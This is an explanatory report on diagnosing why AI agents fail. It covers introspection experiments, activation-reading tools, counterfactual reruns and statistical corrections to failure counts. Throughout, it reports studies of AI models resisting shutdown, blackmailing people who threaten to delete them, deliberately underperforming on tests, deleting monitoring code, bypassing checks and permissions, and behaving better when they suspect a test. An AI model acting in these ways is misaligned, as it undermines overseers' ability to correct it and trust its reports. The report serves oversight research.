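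For other behaviour, the researchers measured whether the explanations helped five outside models predict the effects of prompt edits. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate than they were with the transcript alone. These explanations were confident and specific, but often wrong. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations help observers, but on much simpler tasks. When failures are messier, a good coder may judge them better by forming a view from the log before reading the agent's explanation.

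Success in hint tests also does not always carry over to other questions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a method Hase and Potts (2026) developed to make chains of thought more faithful improved results by 35 percentage points in hint tests, but by only two on more general benchmark questions.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) used a simpler kind of explanation. The models classified short texts, for example as positive or negative, and then named the word that mattered most. To make training examples, the researchers blanked out each word in turn and picked the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. They counted an explanation as faithful if blanking out the named word changed the classification.

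Doi and colleagues' training raised the share of faithful explanations of positive and negative judgements from 12% to 30% for the smaller of their two models. The 30% should be compared with the training examples themselves, which passed only 34% of the time, probably because a single word often doesn't decide the classification. Models that had learned to name the deciding word also became better at rewriting a sentence to reverse the classification, so they had learned more than a format. The share of faithful explanations fell in only three of the 18 combinations of model, task and style that the researchers trained and tested directly. They did not train a second model for comparison, so their results can't show whether privileged access played any part.

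### Noticing a thought and knowing a cause

Anthropic has tested more directly whether models can notice what is happening inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026) describes experiments in which he takes the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adds it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. The model is told that this may happen, and is asked whether it detects an injected "thought" and what the thought is about. Lindsey can check the answer because he chose the concept.

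Some trials contain no injection, because otherwise a model that always claimed to notice something would appear to detect every injection. In a follow-up study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) told the model that half of the trials would contain an injection. A model that always said yes would be right about half the time but would seldom name the right concept.

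Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the injection and named the concept, and some other models did so less often. Opus also reported the injection before it had written any text that might have revealed the concept. This is better evidence of access to internal activity than a correct answer about a past action, which a model can often infer from the log. But when a model notices only some injections, its failure to mention a concept doesn't show that the concept was absent.

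Opus's reply also described the injected thought as overly intense and unnaturally prominent. Lindsey warns that these details may be embellishments encouraged by the question's wording. A single reply can therefore contain both a correct observation and invented detail, and an engineer who doesn't know what was injected can't tell them apart.

Some later studies cited in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) suggest that the models may be noticing something less specific than a thought. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) call the ability content-agnostic, which would mean that a model can tell that something has disturbed its activity without necessarily knowing what. Fornasiere and colleagues (2026) report that models also recognise when their activity contains random noise, which has no content. Sensing that something is abnormal would help little after most failures. Whatever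 led the agent to delete its monitoring code, for example, was an ordinary part of its processing.

Even a model that perfectly detected every concept might not know why it acted, because Roy and colleagues' point about decoders also applies to a model that reads its own state. Finding out whether a thought made a difference requires comparing the run with one in which the agent did not have that thought, and the agent has been through only one.

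Karvonen and colleagues found this gap when they gave Opus 4.8 tools that translate another model's internal activity into words or lists of concepts. Opus predicted the effects of prompt edits no better with the tools than without them. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For 479 edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's output included the causal link only three times.

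In one of their cases, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. The model Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The tool's reading of Gemma's activity was full of references to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity. But "xqc" was the default setting of a different tool listed in the prompt, and when the researchers changed that default, Gemma stopped choosing the channel. The reading may have been accurate, but it led Opus to the wrong cause.

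The same problem affects statements about what a model believed. In a summary of the study for Anthropic, Karvonen and colleagues discuss a recent safety report's claim that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions had it not thought bypassing them was legitimate. The researchers advise treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive evidence, and ideally checking them by changing the model's prompt or internal activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

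## How can a cause be established by experiment?

Reading a model's internal activity or asking the model why it acted can only suggest a cause. To test the suggestion, an investigator has to change the suspected cause and run the model again. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper that *If we had a misalignment warning shot* accompanies, does this in six environments where models behave in worrying ways, for example by cheating or taking shortcuts. The researchers read the chain of thought to form hypotheses, then test them mainly by editing the prompt or the environment. Nobody can look up a model's true motive, so they rely on independent experiments that point to the same answer.

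### From a guess to a comparison of rates

Suppose the agent that deleted its monitoring code wrote in its chain of thought that the module was slowing down requests. An engineer could test this as follows:

1. Read the chains of thought from several runs and list the possible reasons. The agent may have wanted speed, or it may have wanted to escape monitoring.
2. Work out what each reason predicts. If the agent wanted speed, it should delete the module less often when the performance report lists the module as fast. If it wanted to escape monitoring, the report should make little difference.
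3. Edit the report and leave everything else alone.
4. Run the agent many times with each version of the report.
5. Compare how often it deletes the module.

Say the agent deletes the module in 24 of 30 runs with the original report and in 9 of 30 with the edited one. The rate falls from 80% to 30%, or by 50 percentage points. Another 60 runs would give a slightly different figure, so the engineer needs a margin of error:

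95% interval = (p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/30 + 0.3 × 0.7/30), or about 22 points, so the true fall in the failure rate is probably between 28 and 72 points. Speed clearly matters, but it might account for anywhere from a third to nine-tenths of the deletions. The agent still deleted a fast module in nine runs, so something else probably contributes.

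With 10 runs of each version, the margin of error would be 38 points. Detecting a small effect takes far more runs. In Aditya and Gerson's email experiment, several edits, such as removing the legal concerns, lowered the whistleblowing rate by around 10 points. If the rate fell from 65% to 55%, an engineer would need about 180 runs of each version to reduce the margin to 10 points.

The causes of rare failures are also hard to establish. If an agent fails in 13% of runs, an engineer will see about four failures in 30 runs. Suppose an edited version then produces none in another 30. The edit may not have fixed the problem, because if it did nothing, all four failures would still fall in the unedited group about 6% of the time.

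Testing many edits makes a false positive more likely. If an engineer tests 15 edits that have no effect, and the tests are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one will appear to work at the usual 5% significance threshold (1 − 0.95^15). The engineer should therefore confirm a promising edit with a fresh set of runs before adding it to a cause record.

More runs from the same prompt don't show whether the same cause operates elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the record of a single incident to learn what had driven Mythos 5's attack. To learn how widespread such attacks are, they had to build 100 different simulated cybersecurity tasks and give them to eight models.

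### An automated investigator

CHIVE, the system that Karvonen and colleagues used to test whether models can predict themselves, carries out this procedure with little human help. It has four steps:

1. Sample: CHIVE runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen: Another model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, such as "Does the response misstate the function's range?"
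3. Investigate: An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, reruns the model after each edit, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Verify: A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE discards weakly supported ones.

The yes-or-no question stays the same throughout the investigation, because an investigator who can redefine the behaviour halfway through can make almost any edit look effective. CHIVE also excludes behaviour that occurs in less than 30% of responses, since random variation would hide the effects.

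In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain some animation code. The code contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but 26 of Gemma's 30 responses gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, one of 30 responses contained the mistake.

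That edit alone doesn't show which property of the old names mattered, so the agent tried other names. "Upper" and "lower" also produced the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so Gemma seems to have relied on names that suggest a range instead of working through the arithmetic. Together, the edits support this explanation much better than the first edit alone, because they rule out that Gemma does better with short names or with any change.

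Other causes would be hard to guess from a log. A model converting a user's code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. The agent found that the model did the same in other MATLAB prompts but never in R or JavaScript. In another conversation, a model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review because the system prompt told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". According to the investigation's summary, the model always refused or objected to part of the request when that line was removed, but such summaries can be partly wrong. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as established, not CHIVE's written explanations.

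A CHIVE investigation thorough enough for evaluation costs about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the model under study. That is roughly ten times what one version of AgentRx costs to code a trajectory, but CHIVE tests its explanation. Investigating agents would cost more, because CHIVE's usual prompts have at most 8,000 characters and the responses are short, whereas an agent's log can run to hundreds of thousands of words. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses CHIVE to produce training data about another model, Qwen3.6-27B.

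### Can reading activations replace the experiment?

The tools that failed to help Opus 4.8 predict the effects of prompt edits read activations, the numbers that make up a model's internal activity. If such a tool could reveal causes, an engineer could skip some of the reruns. Karvonen and colleagues tested three:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations.
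- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a chosen point in the text.
- A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many separate features, each with a short label.

Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. It did this with the transcript alone and with each tool, which it could use up to five times per question. The researchers scored how reliably it gave higher probabilities to the edits that worked, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, no tool changed the score by more than about 0.01 with any of the settings tried, and all the differences could have been due to chance.

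The researchers tried hard to find a benefit. They repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictors, used a second model as the subject, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool, but none of this helped. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which regularly uses such tools in its safety reports, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

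Opus did use the tools. In the randomNum case, one tool described Gemma as generating a number "between min and max", which correctly pointed to the parameter names. But misleading outputs cancelled out such successes, and Opus usually had to infer causes from concepts that appeared close together.

The same kinds of tools succeeded in earlier tests because what they had to find was missing from the transcript. Researchers had trained a model to have a hidden quirk, such as keeping a secret word, and asked an investigator to find it. The word shows up in the activations but not in the conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of Gemma's mistake, by contrast, was visible in the prompt, so reading the activations mostly revealed what the transcript already contained.

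Karvonen and colleagues limit their conclusion. Most of the behaviours they studied were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and they suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may leave clearer traces. They tested only tools that read activations, not methods that follow a computation through the network's connections. They also chose questions that an experiment could settle, so anyone with access to the model could get the answer by running it. Companies have more use for these tools when no clean experiment exists, for example when they want to know whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test.

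The tools can suggest hypotheses, but an investigator with a capable model probably won't run short of those anyway, and the harder job is choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The descriptions came from people who already knew the answer, which may have made guessing easier.

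### The shortcut that Kimi took

*Model Incrimination* goes further than CHIVE by trying to establish a motive. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed an automatic check in 13% of runs instead of fixing the errors that kept it from saving its work.

In its chain of thought, Kimi mentioned how much work the fixes would be and also made excuses, such as that its approach was more proper than the user's. The researchers then tested separately whether Kimi was avoiding work and whether it knew that the developer would disapprove.

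If Kimi took shortcuts out of laziness, it should have taken fewer when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly. Confusion about the task would have led Kimi to sometimes recommend leaving the errors alone, which it never did. These results count against confusion and support laziness, which the first test could have counted against.

The smooth fall in shortcuts is better evidence than a single comparison would have been. Removing all the errors would also have ended the shortcuts, but it would have shown nothing about their cause, because Kimi could then have saved its work without taking one. If laziness was the cause, shortcuts should fall gradually as the amount of work does, and few other explanations predict this.

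The choice between a narrow and a broad review tested for concealment. If Kimi knew the developer would disapprove of the shortcut and wanted to hide it, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing the errors properly, but it did not.

That result is much weaker evidence than the fall in the rate of shortcuts. Kimi may have suspected a test, or may not have understood the choice. It may also have known that it was breaking the rules but been unwilling to cover it up. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent that knew it was breaking the rules would show a detectable preference in 40% of such experiments, and one that didn't know would appear to show one in 5%. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the agent knew would rise to 89% after seeing a preference, but fall only to 39% after seeing none.

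Shortcuts were also rare. In 100 runs there would be about 13 with shortcuts to compare with 87 honest ones. If Kimi chose the narrow review about half the time, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be 29 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate tendency to hide the shortcut.

The researchers found no substantial evidence of misalignment but warn that they could easily be wrong. A cause record could therefore list laziness with fairly high confidence, but it should leave the field for a mistake or knowing violation undetermined.

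### Shutdown, blackmail and a low score

The mathematics models seemed to be protecting themselves when they disabled their shutdown mechanism, but they stopped disabling it once Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority.

This is good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, because a model with such a drive should resist whichever instruction has priority, or look for a less obvious way to stay on. It doesn't rule out a weak preference that a clear instruction can override. Mythos 5, by contrast, sometimes attacked even after Järviniemi and colleagues explicitly told it not to, so unclear instructions can't fully explain its attacks. UK AISI's work on unsanctioned behaviour has also used clarifying instructions this way, along with other changes to a model's environment.

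Anthropic found that leading models would take harmful actions in simulated scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, though it has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises work by Hopman and colleagues on models that blackmail people who threaten to delete them. The prompt told the model to analyse its situation and what this meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

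So the instruction made a very large difference, but it is less clear that the cause was benign. Aditya and Gerson distinguish motives from enabling conditions. In their email experiment, the model's ethical concerns were a motive for warning investors, and the absence of anyone checking the logs was an enabling condition that made it more likely to act on those concerns. Removing an enabling condition can stop the behaviour without removing the motive. The instruction in the blackmail test might have been an enabling condition, prompting Claude to act on a preference for continuing to exist that it would otherwise not have acted on. It might equally have led Claude to believe that the user wanted it to defend its goals.

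The instruction wasn't strictly necessary for the blackmail, since Claude still blackmailed people in 18% of runs without it. Those runs need a separate explanation.

A further experiment could help separate these readings. Researchers could keep the instruction and remove the threat of deletion, while giving Claude a different reason to put pressure on someone. If Claude blackmailed as often as before, the threat to its survival would have little effect on the rate. If the blackmail stopped, both the instruction and the threat would be needed to produce the usual rate, and calling the cause benign would leave out the threat. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the chain of thought had a negligible effect on the rate of blackmail. This is some evidence against self-preservation as the motive, but the motive could still have affected the rate without those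 sentences.

The same kind of dispute has arisen over models that deliberately do badly on tests. In one such test, the model finds documentation saying that it won't be deployed if it scores too well. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, has deliberately underperformed in this situation. Some people think the model worked out which score would benefit it and gave wrong answers to get that score. Others think it may have taken the documentation for an instruction. *Model Incrimination* found that DeepSeek R1 often read the documentation as telling it to underperform. Nearly everything in a model's training environment is relevant to its task, so a model may learn to treat a surprising document as a hint about what to do.

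The result for DeepSeek R1 makes the innocent explanation for o3's behavior more credible but can't establish it, because two models can give the same wrong answers for different reasons. Researchers could give o3 the same document with a clear instruction to answer as well as it can whatever the consequences. If it did well, confusion would be a more likely explanation. They could also change the document so that a high score would block the deployment of an unrelated model. o3 should then stop underperforming if it was protecting itself, but keep underperforming if it was treating the document as instructions.

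### Rerunning from the middle

If an agent fails only after hours of work, rerunning it from the beginning is wasteful, and the agent may never reach the same situation again. Järviniemi and colleagues avoided this by starting their reruns just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They edited its working summary, which agents produce anyway so that they can continue when their logs get too long.

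Investigators can also use reruns to find where a run went wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests something like a binary search, in which the investigator restarts the agent from the middle of the run and checks how often it still fails. If it nearly always fails, the important turn came earlier, and if it seldom does, the turn came later. In a run of 64 turns, six rounds of 30 reruns would find the turn with 180 reruns in total, while testing every turn would take 1,920. This works only if the failure becomes likely at one particular turn rather than gradually.

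*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an automatic debugger for teams of agents. It divides a failed run into attempts, each beginning where the agents made a new plan. For each attempt, a language model proposes which step went wrong and writes a correction, either to the plan or to the lead agent's instructions. DoVer then restores the state before that step, makes the correction, and lets the agents continue. Success at the task supports the diagnosis, and failure counts against it if the agents carried out the correction.

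In tests with Magentic-One, DoVer turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. With different agents and mathematics problems, it did so for 49% of failures. On the Magentic-One tasks, it confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the proposed diagnoses and left the rest undecided, perhaps partly because it can only change the messages between agents. If the web-browsing agent can't search within a page, telling it to do so won't help, and the run will fail whether or not the diagnosis was right.

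Ma and colleagues preferred reruns to human labels because, when they reviewed 29 runs from Who&When, they considered the label doubtful in 14. In seven of these, they found no clear error at the labelled step. Nine of the 14 contained several attempts, each of which could have its own decisive error. In one run, the lead agent told the browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem, so blaming either agent alone would be misleading. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the doubtful ones, so doubtful labels probably account for some of the poor scores in tests of attribution.

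A corrected rerun can succeed even if the diagnosis is wrong. The agents might have succeeded the next time without any correction, so an engineer should also rerun them several times from the same step with no edit. The correction may also include help unrelated to the supposed error. Suppose an agent fails to find a museum's opening hours, and DoVer blames a badly worded search. If the correction rewrites the search and also names the right website, success shows that the agent needed some help there, but not that the wording was the problem. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* that their method repaired 71.3% of failed workflows, but because a repair can succeed despite a wrong diagnosis, that figure should not be read as the share of causes it identified correctly.

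### When an edit changes more than intended

An edit rarely changes only one thing. In another experiment from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would help an older model solve mathematics problems. It often cheated by copying the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. When the researchers made Kimi write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They concluded that it had originally cheated out of poor judgement, since it behaved well once it had to think about whether it was cheating.

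That is plausible, but Kimi could also tell from the new requirement that somebody cared about copied answers and might be checking. A model that had been cheating knowingly could have stopped for that reason. One way to distinguish between the explanations would be to remind Kimi of the problem once, without asking it to report anything.

An edit can also change too little. If the engineer in the monitoring example corrects the performance report but misses a code comment describing the module as slow, the agent may still delete the module to improve speed, and the engineer will wrongly conclude that speed wasn't the reason. CHIVE addresses some of these problems by having a language model flag edits that changed several things at once, which removes about 10% of all edits. It also has another agent redo each edit from a short description, and drops the roughly 10% of results that don't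 recur.

Even after a clean edit, several motives may remain possible. In the email experiment, removing the ethical content had the largest effect of any single edit, which suggests that Kimi K2.5 acted mainly out of concern for the people under surveillance. But when Aditya and Gerson changed who would receive the email, the rate of whistleblowing ranged from 88% for the company's board to 11% for its landlords. It was only 29% for a reporter and 23% for a regulator, even though they could have done something about the surveillance. Kimi was most likely to report the surveillance to people with money at stake. Anyone who stopped after the first experiment would have recorded the wrong motive, or only part of the right one. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several motives together.

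Models may also behave differently because they notice the experiment. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that detects that its surroundings are artificial from one that works out what the researchers are testing and adjusts its behaviour to suit. Only the second has a clear way to game the result. In the email experiment, Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but it blew the whistle about equally often whether or not it wrote this. The researchers still excluded the runs in which it mentioned a test. Such checks only catch awareness that the model puts into words.

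The problem is getting worse with newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their edited reruns because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Six of the seven other models frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, but it also wrote more often that someone might be testing its alignment, which may partly explain its better behaviour. Such suspicion makes good behaviour harder to trust than bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 said much the same while attacking a real person.

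Researchers disagree about why o3 cheated less after OpenAI's safety training. Some argue that the training mostly taught o3 to avoid cheating for the right reasons. Others reply that part of the improvement came from o3 learning to behave well when it recognised a test of its alignment, and that it still cheats in ordinary use. Both sides could be right, because training can greatly reduce a behaviour for good reasons without eliminating it. To see how much of the improvement is real, researchers would have to compare o3's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in tests it can't tell from normal work.

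Some people doubt that it makes sense to look for motives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports Jack Lindsey's point that a model may hold a belief at one point in the text and lack it at another. Factors in the underlying language model may also influence its replies in ways that have little to do with the character it presents to users. If so, the question of what Kimi "really" wanted may have no good answer.

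In reply, the post defines a motive as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does in many different situations. On this definition, "laziness" means only that Kimi takes more shortcuts as the work increases, here and in other tasks, whether or not it feels reluctant. The definition also allows for motives that people would be unlikely to guess. Aditya and Gerson found that DeepSeek R1 deceived users in one experiment because it was staying consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written into its history. The other models they tested did not do this.

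A motive in this sense has to predict behaviour beyond the case that suggested it. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheats at puzzles, and instructions do little to stop it. If a general willingness to cheat were the cause, the model should also cheat against people, but most of the cheating disappeared when researchers had it play against a human. An investigator who had recorded "dishonesty" as the cause after the first experiment would need a narrower explanation, perhaps that the model treats a puzzle with no opponent as something to beat by any means.

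## How should recorded causes decide what gets fixed?

A company that knows why its agent fails can seldom fix everything at once, so it has to choose what to change. Cause codes help because each code points to a kind of repair, and the counts suggest how much harm each repair would prevent. But some codes are wrong, and repairs can do harm of their own, so fixing the most frequently recorded cause is often a poor choice.

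### Which repair goes with which cause

| Recorded cause | What to repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Instructions | Say which of two conflicting instructions takes priority |
| Faulty tool or bad data | Environment | Replace a price list that is a year out of date |
| Missing check | Scaffolding | Hold back emails that contain identity documents until the user approves |
| Trained tendency | Training data or reward | Stop rewarding programs that pass their tests by cheating |
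| Knowing violation | Restrictions first, then retraining | Remove the agent's permission to edit its monitoring code, then train against the behaviour |

For a knowing violation, restrictions work quickly but cover only the actions somebody thought to restrict, while retraining takes longer and may fail. A company also has intermediate options between doing nothing and withdrawing the model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests monitoring the model more closely, although this makes it less useful, or giving the safety team more staff and computing power.

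The mapping can be much finer for a single kind of software. Ma and colleagues' tool FlowFixer repairs agentic workflows, which developers assemble from ready-made parts such as a language model, a search tool and a piece of code. It distinguishes sixteen root causes and assigns each to one of seven repair strategies. If an outside service was unavailable, for example, the workflow should retry, and if the model lacked knowledge, the developer should use a better model or supply the missing information. The strategy narrows the changes that FlowFixer considers but doesn't specify the exact change.

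In one case, a workflow planned a summer trip to Iceland with no hotels and with activities unsuitable for summer. FlowFixer traced the failure to an early step that split the request into smaller tasks, because its prompt didn't tell the model to preserve the user's constraints. The repair was to rewrite that prompt. An engineer who looked only at the finished itinerary might have improved the hotel search, which wouldn't have helped because none of the tasks involved finding hotels.

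In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that a system prompt can suppress certain odd habits that a model learned from its training data. Changing the prompt is far cheaper than retraining, but the habit presumably remains and could return in a product with a different system prompt. The record should therefore list the cause as a trained tendency, even if the company decides to fix the failure by changing the prompt.

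### Why the commonest cause may not come first

The value of a repair depends on more than how many failures share the cause:

net benefit = failures × loss per failure × share prevented − cost of repair

The figures below are invented and cover one quarter. Losses and costs are in the same unit.

| Cause | Failures | Loss per failure | Share prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
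| Unclear instructions | 90 | 1 | 50% | 15 | 30 |
| Trained tendency to skip tests | 40 | 3 | 60% | 60 | 12 |
| Unnecessary permission | 12 | 20 | 90% | 10 | 206 |

Unclear instructions cause the most failures, but removing the permission is worth almost seven times as much as clarifying them. The ranking also depends on the period counted. If the repairs last a year and the failures would otherwise continue at the same rate, retraining yields 228 and clearer instructions yield 165, so retraining moves ahead of clearer instructions.

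When failures have several causes, the benefits of fixing each one don't add up. In the earlier example of 80 passport leaks, removing the email permission would have prevented 60 on its own, but only 10 if a filter was already in place. The company should therefore recalculate the benefit of each remaining fix after every repair instead of working down the original list.

Repairs can also break things that used to work, and this risk matters more when an agent is already reliable. *DAAF* (2026) describes a method for finding which editable part of an agent system to change. On a set of telecoms tasks, its repairs fixed 62.65% of failures but caused 3.23% of previously successful tasks to fail. If a company applied a repair with those rates to every run of an agent that already succeeds 95% of the time, then in 1,000 runs the repair would fix about 31 of the 50 failures and break about 31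 of the 950 successes.

### Why voluntary reports mislead

The number of failures in the formula is often too low because most failures go unreported. Suppose faulty tools cause 100 failures and knowing violations cause 200. Users notice and report half of the tool failures, because an error message makes them obvious, but only 5% of the knowing violations. The reports will contain 50 tool failures and 10 knowing violations, so tool failures will appear five times as common when they are actually half as common.

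Better coding can't correct this, because the missing failures never reach a coder. The mix also depends on who reports. METR's list of agent incidents includes only two that companies reported in confidence, so it is weak evidence of how common each kind of incident is inside companies. And when a company starts looking harder for failures, its count will rise even if its agents are improving.

A company can avoid much of the problem by checking a random sample of its own logged runs for failures. It then also knows how many runs each failure came from. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun monitoring the traffic of their internal coding agents. Monitoring misses some failures too, but it doesn't depend on anybody being willing to report them.

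### Correcting the count for coding errors

The coder's errors distort the counts further. Two numbers describe them. For the code "knowing violation", sensitivity is the share of real knowing violations that the coder labels correctly, and specificity is the share of all other failures that the coder correctly labels as something else. The share of failures with the code is then:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

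The first part of the sum is the violations that the coder caught, and the rest is false alarms. Solving for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language-model judges:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a coder labels 60 of 200 failures as knowing violations and the other 140 as mistakes, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. The observed share is 0.3, so the true share is (0.3 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. That means 80 knowing violations instead of 60:

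| | Coded "knowing violation" | Coded "mistake" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a knowing violation | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Really a mistake | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The coder made 44 errors, but the count is off by only 20 because the errors partly cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports the same effect with a judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. The judge made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points. A total can therefore be fairly accurate even when many records are wrong, and the formula can't identify which ones.

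### When a "mistake" justifies the stronger repair

The corrected table can change what the company should do about the 140 failures coded as mistakes. Suppose a cheap repair, such as clearer instructions, would prevent only real mistakes, while a stronger one, such as a restriction, would prevent knowing violations as well. The stronger repair costs an extra c for each failure. Since 32 of the 140 are really knowing violations, it is worth the extra cost when

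(32/140) × loss > c

With a loss of 10 per failure and a c of 2, the left side is about 2.3, so the stronger repair is the better choice, even though each label of "mistake" has a 77% chance of being right. The label gives the more likely cause, but the company also has to consider what happens if the label is wrong. Here the stronger repair is better whenever the loss per failure is more than about 4.4 times c.

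The margin is thin, though, and depends on how accurately the company has estimated its coder's sensitivity. If sensitivity were 0.7 instead of 0.6, only 20 of the 140 would be hidden violations, the left side would fall to 1.4, and the cheap repair would be the better choice. If it were 0.5, there would be 50 hidden violations and the left side would rise to 3.6. A company that had estimated sensitivity from 30 known violations couldn't rule out either figure.

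*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) expresses this uncertainty by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing new data and slightly different values for sensitivity and specificity, and reporting the range that contains 95% of the results. In the example, if the coder is tested on 30 known violations and 60 known mistakes, a standard approximation gives a range of roughly 40 to 120 knowing violations.

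The company could also thoroughly investigate a random sample of the 140 supposed mistakes. A sample of 40 should contain about nine hidden violations. The resulting estimate would have a margin of error of more than ten percentage points, but it wouldn't rely on the coder's past accuracy, and the nine cases might have something in common that the coder could learn to spot. In the meantime, it makes sense to choose the repair that is easier to undo, such as a restriction the company can lift next month, because a leaked passport can't be taken back.

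The calculation also assumes that all failures are equally serious. A knowing violation may well be more serious, because an agent that knows it is breaking the rules may find another way to break them. That would be a further reason to choose the stronger repair.

### Where the correction breaks down

The formula is unreliable when the coder is inaccurate. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is zero for a coder who guesses, and the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). In the example, the denominator is 0.5, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of two points in the estimate of the true share. With a sensitivity of 0.35 and a specificity of 0.75, the denominator would be 0.1 and the same error would become ten points.

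Too few test cases can also produce impossible results. In the catalogue study, the specificity for one film dataset was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. This is especially likely for rare causes because a random sample contains few of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the labelling between the two kinds of case that reduces the final margin of error.

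A count of zero may mean only that the coder can't recognise the cause. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model judge that caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of defect in conversations with transaction agents. If a judge like this flags 10% of cases and raises no false alarms, the true rate is about 50%. But the judge in the paper flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and we can infer almost nothing about the true rate from that. The same problem affects the judge that Barke and colleagues tested on customer-service failures, because it never recognised missing information from the user as a cause. No formula can estimate how often a cause occurs if the coder never records it, so people have to read a sample of the failures themselves.

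The correction also assumes that the coder is as accurate on the cases it later codes as on the cases used to test it. That may stop being true when the company switches to an agent that writes less in its chain of thought, because knowing violations would then be harder to recognise. The company should retest the coder after every such change.

Finally, the test needs correct answers, and for knowing violations at least some of them should come from counterfactual edits. The people who decide the answers should not see the coder's label first. In the catalogue study, the form showed human reviewers the judge's verdict, which could have influenced them to agree with it and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

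### Does naming a cause improve the repair?

Coding the causes of failures is worthwhile only if it leads to better repairs. The evidence is encouraging, but most of it comes from tests in which a failed task is retried.

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which groups 14 failure modes under three headings: poor specification, poor coordination between agents, and weak checking of results. They used it to choose repairs for ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Clearer roles and repeated rounds of review raised ChatDev's success rate by roughly 15 percentage points at best, and it still failed most of its tasks. The test had only about 30 programs, so the gain was about five programs. The repairs helped, but an engineer might have thought of them without the taxonomy, so it is unclear how much the taxonomy contributed.

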